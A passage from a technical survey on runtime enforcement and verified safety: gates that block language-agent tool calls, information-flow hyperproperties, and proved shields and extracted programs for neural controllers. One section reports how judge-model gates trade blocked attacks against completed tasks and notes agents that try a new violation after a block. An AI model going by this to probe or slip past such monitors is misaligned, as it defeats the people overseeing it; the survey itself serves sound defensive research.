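The method fails when an action can't wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to really send it. This is a serious limitation for language agents, because many of their tool calls have outside effects and return results that the agent needs for its next step. *What Can Be Enforced?* therefore considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible action. If the predicates are correct, such a gate can enforce exactly the safety policies whose state it can track, which excludes the payment rule.

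In practice, a company can replace the liveness requirement with a safety requirement that is close enough, such as requiring confirmation before payment or limiting the number of steps between payment and confirmation. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check for unfinished obligations when the agent tries to end its session. Each substitute has a drawback. Requiring confirmation before payment rules out sessions that would have confirmed afterward, and a check at the end can come too late to undo the payment.

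### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can't be checked on a single trace, even after it has finished. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a merger and then schedules a public meeting for Tuesday. Nothing in the trace looks wrong. But suppose the agent would have chosen Thursday if the public request had been the same and the file had said the merger was off. The choice of day then reveals the content of the file, and detecting this requires both runs.

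Non-interference requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses it as a main example of a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of traces a system can produce. No single trace can refute it, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces are possible. For the same reason, Jha and Seshia define a specification as a set of acceptable programs rather than the usual set of acceptable traces.

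Hyperproperties differ in how much evidence it takes to refute them. In a strict version of non-interference, runs that look the same to outsiders at the start must keep looking the same, so the two meetings are a counterexample. More permissive versions allow some randomness. One requires that for any two possible runs, a third possible run combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. No finite collection of traces can refute this, because the missing run might be possible but not yet observed. The same is true of limits on averages. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, the mean response time over all runs must be below one second, and further fast runs could always bring the mean back under that limit. "The agent rejects at most 1% of legitimate refund requests" has the same form.

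The CEGIS loop can still work when a fixed number of traces is enough to refute a requirement, with pairs or larger groups of traces as counterexamples. Clarkson and Schneider show that a requirement refutable by k traces is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Copying the system multiplies the state space, so a system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states. To express such requirements, Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and their co-authors (2014) proposed HyperLTL, which extends linear temporal logic with statements about several runs at once, such as "for every pair of runs". Language agents add a further difficulty because they often pick their words partly at random. Two runs may differ by chance, so a difference between them does not prove a leak.

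### Blocking more than necessary

Systems often avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow actually enforce a safety property that implies there is no such flow. The most extreme rule allows nothing, which prevents every leak. A less extreme one is "No network access after reading a confidential file." If the predicates cover every channel to the outside, the file can't influence anything that outsiders see afterward. But the rule also stops the agent from using the network to schedule an unrelated meeting.

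*What Can Be Enforced?* measures what overblocking can cost, although with gates based on judge models instead of symbolic rules. A small language agent ran 949 test episodes under each of three conditions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

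The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a quarter. The lighter gate reduced completed tasks only slightly, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

Nobody could have calculated these results from traces recorded without a gate, because an agent may act differently after a block. The paper describes two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other tries a new violation, so the same rule has different consequences for each. The effect also appeared in a paired comparison of 389 tasks, where 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and five succeeded only with it. A rule that fits every recorded trace therefore still needs testing with the agent running under it.

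### Exact rules that nobody can read

Even a sufficient vocabulary can produce a rule that is too long to be useful. The standard example is parity. Suppose an action is unsafe exactly when an odd number of ten predicates hold. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, 512 are unsafe, so a rule that lists each unsafe combination has 512 entries.

Written as a list of conjunctions, one for each branch, this rule needs at least 512 conjunctions, with 5,120 conditions in total. A conjunction that leaves out a predicate matches pairs of patterns that differ only in that predicate. One pattern in each pair is odd and the other is even, so the conjunction blocks a safe pattern. Every conjunction must therefore include all ten predicates, so it matches only one pattern. Shorter conjunctions don't give a good approximation either, because each matches exactly as many safe patterns as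 unsafe ones.

Few real policies depend on parity, but many depend on counting. The rule "Block a transfer that shows at least five of these ten warning signs" is easy to understand, but writing it as a list of conjunctions takes 252 entries, one for each way to choose five signs from ten.

A rule's length depends on the language it is written in. A flow chart can compute parity with 19 questions if it keeps track of whether the count so far is odd or even. Likewise, an "at least k of these" operator reduces the warning-sign rule to one line, but it again makes the search larger. With ten predicates, the operator adds 5,120 candidates, one for each choice of predicates and threshold, and with 20 it adds about 10.5 million.

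## Proved safety programs for neural controllers

The CEGIS loop offers the strongest guarantees when its checker is a proof tool. Controllers for physical systems come closest to allowing one, because engineers can write the physics of a pendulum or a line of cars as equations and define "unsafe" as a limit on an angle or a distance. Researchers have used such descriptions to build shields for trained networks and prove that the shields work, at least in the simulated system.

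Zhu and colleagues developed the method that later researchers compare their own shields with. For each network, it produces a short program that could control the system by itself, and a proof that the system never reaches an unsafe state under that program's control.

### A program that imitates the network

In Zhu and colleagues' first example, a pendulum starts within 20° of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 20° per second. A state is unsafe if the angle reaches 90° or the angular velocity reaches 90° per second. A trained network kept the pendulum upright, but the available verification tools could not prove that it would do so indefinitely. The researchers therefore looked for a simpler program that behaves like the network.

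Their sketch multiplies the angle η by one unknown number and the angular velocity ω by another, then adds the results:

`return θ₁·η + θ₂·ω`

The network serves as an oracle that answers membership queries: given a state, it returns an action. The search for θ₁ and θ₂ works as follows:

1. Set both numbers to zero.
2. Nudge them in a random direction, and separately in the opposite direction, and run both resulting programs in the simulator.
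3. Score each run. Every safe state costs the squared difference between the program's action and the network's action in that state, and every unsafe state costs a large fixed penalty.
4. Move the numbers toward the nudge with the better score, and repeat until they settle.

For the pendulum, the search returned the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, which a reader can understand. If the pendulum leans right and is moving further right, both terms are negative, so the program pushes hard to the left.

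Zhu and colleagues tried to find a good linear program directly, without the network, on a version of the task that limited the action to between −1 and 1. Despite much tuning, neither reinforcement learning nor random search found one that worked. With the network's actions as a guide, the search found one quickly.

### Three conditions for a proof

The penalty in step 3 makes an unsafe program unlikely, but the simulator only visits some of the states. For a proof, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, a function E that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

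- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

A run begins with E ≤ 0, and no step can raise E, so E never becomes positive. The states with E ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. Since E is positive at every unsafe state, the run is safe however long it lasts.

Finding E means filling in another sketch, this time a polynomial with an unknown coefficient for each term. The user chooses the polynomial's maximum degree, usually four, and an optimization solver looks for coefficients that satisfy all three conditions.

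If the solver finds no certificate of a given degree, the program might be unsafe, or it might be safe but have no certificate of that degree. The solver also may not return a state that explains the failure, so the loop would lack its usual kind of counterexample.

### Halving the starting region

Zhu and colleagues' solution is to count any starting state that no proof covers yet as a counterexample. The loop then builds up a program branch by branch:

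1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers.
2. Search for a linear program and a certificate for the whole starting region.
3. If the proof fails, halve the size of the region around the chosen state and search again.
4. If it succeeds, save the program as a new branch, with its certificate as the condition for using it.
5. Stop when the certificates together cover every starting state. Otherwise, return to step 1.

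Their worked example is the Duffing oscillator, a system with a position x and a velocity y. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and neither may go beyond 5 in either direction. The loop first picked the state x = −0.46, y = −0.36. After shrinking the region, it found the program 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate. The certificate did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the loop used that state as the next counterexample and found a second program. The result has two branches:

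```
if 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0:
    return 0.39x − 1.41y
else if 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² + … + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0:
    return 0.88x − 2.34y
else: abort
```

At the counterexample, the first polynomial is about 1,129 and the second is about −164, so the second branch applies. Together, the two branches are proved safe for every starting state, though neither is on its own.

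The loop may never end, because step 3 can keep halving the region if no linear program has a certificate near some starting state. But it finished on all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

### The shield at work

Because the proof covers only the program, the shield has to check each action the network proposes. It uses the equations of motion to predict the state that the action would lead to. If that state lies inside the proved region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which keeps the system inside the region.

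Zhu and colleagues ran each of the 15 systems 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. In seven of them, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These are the other eight:

| System | State variables | Branches in program | Failures of network alone | Shield interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
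| Pole on a cart | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

No run reached an unsafe state with the shield on. For the pendulum, the shield intervened only 65 times in five million decisions and prevented all 60 failures.

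The oscillator needed far more interventions, at almost 2% of decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of them prevented an unsafe decision, leaving about 24,000 that were unnecessary. They attribute the excess to the search, which gives safety more weight than resemblance to the network when the network makes many unsafe decisions. In the eight-car platoon, every intervention was necessary. The network often repeated an unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to correct it several times in a row.

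The programs are worse controllers than the networks they imitate. In all 15 systems, the program alone took longer to reach a steady state than the shielded network did. For the pole on a cart, the program took 1,913 steps on average and the shielded network took 681. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the network and use the program only as a fallback.

### What a reader can get from a quartic

The pendulum program −12.05η − 5.87ω is for the loose 90° limit, under which the shield never intervened. The results in the table come from a stricter version that forbids angles above 23°, and its program is much harder to read. Each of its three branches returns a linear action, but the condition for the first branch begins 17,533η⁴ + 13,732η³ω + 3,831η²ω² and has ten more terms. The other two conditions are just as long.

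A reader can recover some of the meaning with algebra. If the angles are in radians and the angular velocity is zero, the first condition covers leans from about 23° on one side to 15° on the other. The third condition covers leans from about 9° on the first side to 22° on the second, so the third branch handles steeper leans toward the second side than the first branch does. But this is not apparent from the coefficients, and the calculation doesn't cover a moving pendulum, which is the case that matters.

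A reviewer would also struggle to notice an error, since the condition would look equally plausible if someone changed 3,831 to 8,331. A solver could easily check whether the proof still held by retesting the three conditions. The program is also hard to edit by hand, because any change to a coefficient means proving the program safe again.

Simpler conditions would be easier to read, but they describe the safe region less accurately. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the maximum degree of the polynomial. (The intervention counts are comparable only within this test.)

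| System | Degree | Verification time | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 23 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 24 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 173 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
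| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 540 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |

A higher degree made the shield interrupt the network less often. Going from degree four to eight removed about a quarter of the interruptions for the pendulum, but only 4% for the self-driving car, where the added running time almost quadrupled.

The solver ran out of time on the eight-car platoon because polynomials in 16 variables can have so many terms. A polynomial of degree four has at most 15 terms in two variables but 4,845 in 16, and at degree eight the limit in 16 variables rises to about 735,000. The simplest condition that worked for the platoon had degree two, but even that can have 153 terms, which could be too many for anyone to read.

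### A shield in five lines

One way around this is to drop the polynomial. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, introduce a method called Aegis whose shields contain only linear expressions. They print one for a quadcopter next to a shield that Zhu and colleagues' method produced for the same kind of system:

| | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
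|---|---|---|
| When to intervene | When 8.35η⁴ − 0.01η³ω + … + 6.75ω − 16.13 (15 terms) is above zero at the predicted next state | When the network's command differs from the fallback command by more than 0.59 |
| Fallback command | −0.12η − 0.97ω | −0.48η − 1.29ω |

Aegis finds its fallback controller with a counterexample loop that differs from the earlier one:

1. Nudge each input of the simulator slightly, record how the response changes, and build a linear model of the system from the results.
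2. Start with a linear controller from a standard textbook method that balances accuracy against effort.
3. Compute the controller's maximal output admissible set. This contains every starting state from which the controller keeps the linear model within the safety limits forever.
4. Treat any starting state outside this set as a counterexample. Adjust the controller to earn more reward in runs from those states, then return to step 3. If there are no such states, stop.

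These counterexamples are more informative than a failed polynomial search. In the linear model, a start outside the set does lead to an unsafe state, whereas a failed search in Zhu and colleagues' loop means only that no proof has been found yet. In Shi and colleagues' pendulum example, the first controller failed from the corner of the starting region, at 20° and 20° per second. A few rounds of refinement fixed this by changing each coefficient by about 0.01.

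Aegis finds the threshold for intervening, such as 0.59 for the quadcopter, through a separate search that is not backed by a proof. It tries a threshold, runs the shielded network in simulation, and counts the safety violations and unnecessary interventions. It then uses the results so far to choose the next threshold.

The proof covers only runs in which the linear controller makes every decision, but under the shield the network makes nearly all of them. The switching rule keeps each command within 0.59 of the fallback command, but no theorem shows that every such command is safe. By the time the linear controller takes over, small differences between the commands may have added up and carried the system outside the admissible set, where the controller may be unable to rescue it. The rule doesn't check for this, whereas Zhu and colleagues' shield does at every step.

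In Shi and colleagues' tests, switching between the network and a verified fallback at a badly chosen threshold was less safe than using the network alone. The networks were unsafe in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs with no shield, and in 117 with the fallback and a random threshold.

With tuned thresholds, Aegis did very well. Shi and colleagues compared it with the older method on eight control systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, and repeated the experiments ten times:

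| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 0 | 0 |
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

That is 2.2 times less added time, 3.9 times less memory and 1.5 times fewer interventions. Of the two zeros in the first row, one follows from a proof about the modeled system, while the other is a test result.

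Aegis seems to avoid the trade-off between readability and permissiveness, since its rule is both simpler and less intrusive than the older method's. It does so by giving up the proof that the combined system is safe. When Shi and colleagues limited the older method to degree-one polynomials, so that its conditions would also be linear, it found no shield it could prove safe.

The Aegis rule is also readable in a limited sense. A reader can see that it keeps the network close to a simple controller, but can't tell from it which states are dangerous. The reader would also have to rerun the simulations to judge whether 0.59 is a good threshold or 0.8 would do.

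The method also requires a convex safe region, which rules out a region with an obstacle in the middle, and a linear model that describes the system well. In the eight test systems, the linear models were very accurate. Shielding also slowed the networks almost to the speed of the shield's own controller. The networks alone needed an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, compared with 23.6 with Aegis and 25.1 for the shield's controller alone.

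### Shields that change during training

Zhu and colleagues build a shield for a network that has finished training, as do Shi and colleagues. But a robot that learns by trial and error could do damage during training. A fixed shield could protect it, but a cautious one would also prevent it from discovering better behavior. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a system called Revel, which updates the shield as the network learns.

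Revel starts from a simple shield that a person has built and that comes with a proof. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current shield, and run the two together. The network acts whenever its action provably keeps the system inside the shield's invariant, and the shield acts otherwise.
2. **Update.** Improve the network with ordinary reinforcement learning. This can't make the combined system unsafe, because the shield and its invariant stay the same.
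3. **Project.** Build a new shield that imitates the improved system, and prove that it is safe.

Because of the order of these steps, Revel never has to verify a network. Anderson and colleagues report that leading tools failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour, so verifying one repeatedly during training would be impractical. Revel's shields are instead piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the states into regions with straight boundaries and use one linear controller in each.

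The project step contains a loop much like CEGIS. Revel draws a box around the current coefficients of a linear controller, searches it for unsafe controllers, and trims the box to exclude any it finds. It stops when it can prove that every controller left in the box is safe. Then it can adjust the coefficients freely within the box to follow the network more closely.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks. Two standard learning methods, one of them designed for safe exploration, each violated the safety limits during training on eight of the ten. On the pendulum task, the method designed for safety averaged 9,906 violations per training run. Revel is guaranteed to have no violations in the modeled system.

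Revel learned better policies on four tasks than training with a fixed shield did, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible, the car with the fixed shield braked earliest. Revel's car closed the gap faster, braked later, and still avoided a crash. The fixed shield was also safe, but it prevented good driving that Revel's updated shield could allow.

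The proofs took up most of the computing time on eight of the ten tasks, where Revel spent an average of 87% of its time building shields. On the other two, which had simpler safety requirements, it spent less than 10%.

### Certificates that only a machine can use

More recent work often keeps the three conditions but replaces the polynomial with a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how CEGIS spread from software sketches to this kind of problem. The proposer trains a small network to meet the conditions, or a variant of them, on sampled states, and a solver then checks whether the network meets them on all states.

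*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) tested FOSSIL, a tool that uses this loop, on 13 systems with ten random starting networks each. FOSSIL found a certificate in every attempt on ten of the systems. It succeeded in 70% of attempts on a linear system with six variables, needing 11 rounds on average, and in 80% on one with eight variables, needing 17. Each round can take up to 1,000 training passes.

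Their own method removes the loop by computing bounds, during training, on the network's output over whole regions of states instead of at sampled points. It measures how far those bounds are from meeting the conditions. When this measure reaches zero, the certificate is proved without a separate checker. The method succeeded in every attempt on all 13 systems. On the eight-variable system, it took one second on average, compared with 48 seconds for FOSSIL.

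*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) also recommends building the verifier's bounds into training. According to this tutorial, CEGIS typically needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce one that is hard to verify. For a quadrotor, training with the bounds produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

Knowledge about the system can help even more. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In a traffic model with this property, more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. If "unsafe" also means that some variable is too high, the proof can check the highest and lowest corners of a box of states instead of every state inside it, so it needs only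 a limited number of simulator runs.

On a model of interacting populations, a counterexample-guided method that Alavi and colleagues used for comparison found a certificate for two variables but none within 12 hours for three or more. Their own method took ten seconds for 100 variables and also certified a network of 13,659 oscillators. The number of variables is only one obstacle for CEGIS, since FOSSIL handled a nine-variable system in under two seconds in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests. Still, Alavi and colleagues' comparison suggests that a general-purpose loop can struggle with problems that become easy once someone supplies the right fact about the system.

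None of these certificates is a readable rule, because a neural certificate is a list of weights that a person can't inspect for mistakes or adjust. This doesn't weaken the proof, since a machine can check the conditions without anyone understanding the function. In Alavi and colleagues' traffic example, the readable safety rule is the definition of the unsafe set, under which no stretch of road may go above 40 on a scale that ends at 50. They wrote that rule themselves, and the certificate shows that a network of 1,000 stretches satisfies it.

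### What people had to supply

The same division of labor runs through all of these methods:

| Method | What people supplied | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Equations of motion, starting and unsafe states, the form of the program and its certificate | Coefficients, branches and certificates |
| Aegis | A simulator with a reward function, starting states, safety limits, a linear sketch | A linear model, a fallback controller and a threshold |
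| Revel | A worst-case model, unsafe states, a first shield with its proof | Improved shields and their invariants |
| Alavi and colleagues | A simulator, the knowledge that the system is monotone, starting and unsafe states | A neural certificate and, for some tasks, a controller |

In each case, the limits that defined right and wrong behavior were set before the search began. The counterexamples showed where a candidate violated those limits or where a proof was missing, but they could not show that the limits themselves were wrong.

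Those limits strongly affect the results. With the pendulum's limit at 90°, Zhu and colleagues' shield never interrupted the network. When they tightened both the angle and angular velocity limits to 30, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 unshielded runs, and a new shield prevented all 41 with 414 interventions. These limits were chosen rather than derived from the physics, and the right choice depends on whether the pendulum is a laboratory demonstration or a vehicle with a rider.

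The proofs depend just as much on the model of the system. Zhu and colleagues proved safety for a version of each system that moves in steps of a hundredth of a second and approximates some of the equations. Anderson and colleagues built Revel's worst-case models by hand, replacing curves with straight-line upper and lower bounds. Such a model can be wrong in detail and still support a valid proof, as long as the real system stays within the bounds.

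When the system or the requirement changes, people can edit the description and run the search again. Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier without retraining its network, which then failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. The loop produced a new shield from the corrected equations in under ten minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. This is a practical way to maintain a safety program that nobody can edit directly, but someone first has to notice that the system has changed.

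Anderson and colleagues warn that inexpert users may trust a proof whose safety property or model is wrong. One of Zhu and colleagues' systems, which models blood sugar in people with diabetes, illustrates the danger. Its safety requirement sets a minimum glucose level but no maximum. The network never broke this requirement, and the loop proved a fallback program safe, but a controller that let glucose rise to a harmful level could also be proved safe.

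## Readable programs and requirements extracted from trained systems

Proving that a controller is safe requires a definition of the unsafe states. Without one, the trained system can serve as the reference, and any case where a candidate program behaves differently is a counterexample. Researchers have used versions of this approach to produce decision trees, short control programs, automata and temporal-logic formulas. They mostly judge the results by their match to the original system or their score on a task, and sometimes add a proof afterward.

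### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right. A tree extracted from a network works poorly if it is simply fitted to a record of what the network does in the states it visits. The tree makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the record doesn't cover.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this problem with a method called VIPER, which asks the network for its action in the states that the tree reaches:

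1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample from the record, favoring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, and label each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
5. Add these states to the record and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

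Step 4 collects counterexamples along with many states where the tree was already right. The cost in step 2 is the gap between the reward the network predicts after its own action and after the worst available action. In Pong, this gap is small when the ball is far away and large when it is about to pass the paddle. Favoring states with a large gap made the trees much smaller. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) for a perfect score, while a similar loop without the weighting needed 7,967.

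| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What was proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps of a linear model |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes to five sampled states don't change its action |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

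A readable policy can be repaired, as the simplified Pong tree shows. In this game a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle, moving back and forth, may miss it. The researchers found the region where the tree chose a bad action and added one question at the top to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the imitation had introduced the fault. As with Zhu and colleagues' programs, the proof does not cover the network.

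Few of these trees are readable in practice. A person can follow a tree with three nodes, and perhaps one with 31, but not one with 9,757. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that although anyone can look up the conditions that led VIPER's tree to a given action, nobody can work through the computation themselves when the tree is deep. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

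### How 99% agreement can hide every failure

The formula for fidelity is:

fidelity = (test states where both choose the same action) / (all test states)

Suppose a driving network is recorded in 10,000 states, 100 of which require emergency braking. A program that drives exactly like the network but never brakes hard agrees with it on the other 9,900 states, so its fidelity is 99% even though it fails in every emergency.

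If a share q of the test states is dangerous, overall fidelity F is a weighted average:

F = (1 − q) × F_ordinary + q × F_dangerous

In the worst case, all the disagreements fall on dangerous states. If F is the overall fidelity and q is the fraction of states that are dangerous, fidelity on those states is then 1 − (1 − F)/q, or zero if that number is negative. Guaranteeing 90% agreement on dangerous states requires an overall fidelity of 99.9% when 1% of states are dangerous, and 99.99% when 0.1% are. Reporting fidelity on dangerous states separately is much easier, but someone then has to decide which states are dangerous.

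A single disagreement can also ruin a whole run. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, a corridor with a reward of T down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. With T = 300, the best policy moves left for 98 steps and then turns down the passage. A policy that always goes left differs from it on one step in 300, a fidelity of 99.7%, but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right differs at every step until it reaches the right end and earns more than 299.

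VIPER addresses this problem by giving steps like the missed turn more weight when training the tree. But the weights come from the network's own estimates of future reward, so if the reward doesn't penalize a hazard, the weights won't reflect it.

The score has the same limitation. In the cart task, a perfect score requires only that the pole stay above a certain height. When Bastani and colleagues checked whether the pole would settle upright, both the network and the tree failed despite their perfect scores. To get a tree that they could prove stable, they had to train it to imitate a different teacher, a textbook controller with a stability guarantee.

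### Short programs that drive a car

A sketch can keep an extracted policy much shorter than a large tree. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used one for a racing simulator called TORCS. Their sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard type of controller that responds to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate of change. The search fills in the conditions for switching and all the numbers. In simplified notation, this is a program it found for the accelerator:

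```
if car is within 0.001 of the center line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
accelerate = 3.97·(target − rpm)
           + 0.01·(sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79·(previous rpm − current rpm)
```

The program uses two of the simulator's 29 sensor readings. A reader can see that it sets a higher target engine speed when the car is centered on the track.

The method, called NDPS, first trains a network to drive. It generates a pool of programs that imitate the network and picks the one that earns the most reward. It then drives a lap with the current program, records what the network would have done at each point, and searches similar programs for the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. It repeats these last three steps until the reward stops improving.

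Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that took over two minutes per lap on the easier of two tracks, but within the 12-hour limit it found none that could finish a lap of the harder one. No program finished a lap on either track when the researchers kept the network but left out the states from the program's own laps, or when they removed the sketch.

The full method's programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap against 54.3 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. But they steered more smoothly and coped better with faults. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors each failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 meters on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 for the network.

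After the search, Verma and colleagues proved two properties of the program, neither of which concerns whether the car stays on the road. The first is that the acceleration command cannot jump by 0.49 or more if engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings. The second is that the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that this second property is not very useful here because the simulator restricts commands to a much narrower range.

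### When the teacher crashes

A program that copies a bad driver will probably drive badly. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on five tracks, 25 times each, and extracted programs from them. They also introduced a method called PROPEL, which doesn't rely on a fixed teacher. It starts with a simple hand-written controller, trains a network to make small corrections to it, fits a new program to the combination, and repeats. (Revel's training cycle is similar but adds a proof in each round.)

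The table gives the median lap time and the share of the 25 training runs that ended in a policy that crashed:

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 s, 0% | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% |
| E-Road | 323 s, 0% | 90 s, 28% | 127 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 244 s, 0% | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% |
| Ruudskogen | 340 s, 0% | most crashed, 68% | most crashed, 68% | 125 s, 16% |
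| Alpine-2 | 403 s, 0% | most crashed, 92% | most crashed, 92% | 257 s, 16% |

The NDPS programs and VIPER's trees crashed exactly as often as the networks on every track, which suggests that the programs crashed when their teachers did. PROPEL's programs crashed much less often, partly because PROPEL started from the hand-written controller, the only driver in the table that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, its programs failed on several tracks.

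*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) translates a trained network directly into a program, instead of using a separate search to find a program that copies it. The network's units switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, so a decision tree that tests the same sums can reproduce the policy. On several control problems, the resulting programs were short and at least competitive with those from specialized search methods, and often far better. However, each test in the tree can involve many variables at once, which makes the program harder to read.

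### Whether programs generalize better than networks

Researchers have often recommended programs over networks, arguing that programs work better in situations they weren't trained for. In the 2018 experiments, the programs completed all four tracks they hadn't seen, and the network crashed on every one. In 2019, PROPEL's programs usually finished the unseen track in 10 of 20 pairings of training and test track, while the networks did so in 2. In eight of those pairings, the network mostly crashed on its own training track, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

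Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reran several of these comparisons and found that much of the programs' advantage had other causes. They suspected that the racing programs did better on new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. To test this, they halved the reward's weight on forward speed and trained new networks. Many never learned to finish a lap. But of the 13 that learned the easier training track, about three quarters could finish one unseen track and 69% could finish the other. All four that learned the harder track finished both of its test tracks. On one, they averaged 2:46 per lap, against 3:19 for the NDPS program.

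In a set of grid-world tasks, the difference between the programs and the networks came from their inputs. The programs received only the cells next to the agent, while one of the earlier networks received the whole grid and another used a more complicated design with memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus a record of its last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 by 12, it got a perfect score on 100-by-100 grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

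Neither programs nor networks were clearly better on a parking task. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of the 15 networks did, but the average success rate was 16% for programs and 18% for networks.

Programs did clearly outperform the networks in mazes with few walls, where the agent has to remember which cells it has visited. A program search that used a language model to write candidates found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, which solved every test maze. The networks' average score was about 0.1 out of 1. This comparison is also uneven, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and the researchers ran the program search only once.

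These results weaken the claim that programs are inherently safer, but they support choosing a small vocabulary carefully. In the grid tasks, restricting the inputs helped a network about as much as it had helped the programs. The remaining reasons to prefer a program are that people may be able to read it and solvers can check it more easily.

### Automata from recurrent networks

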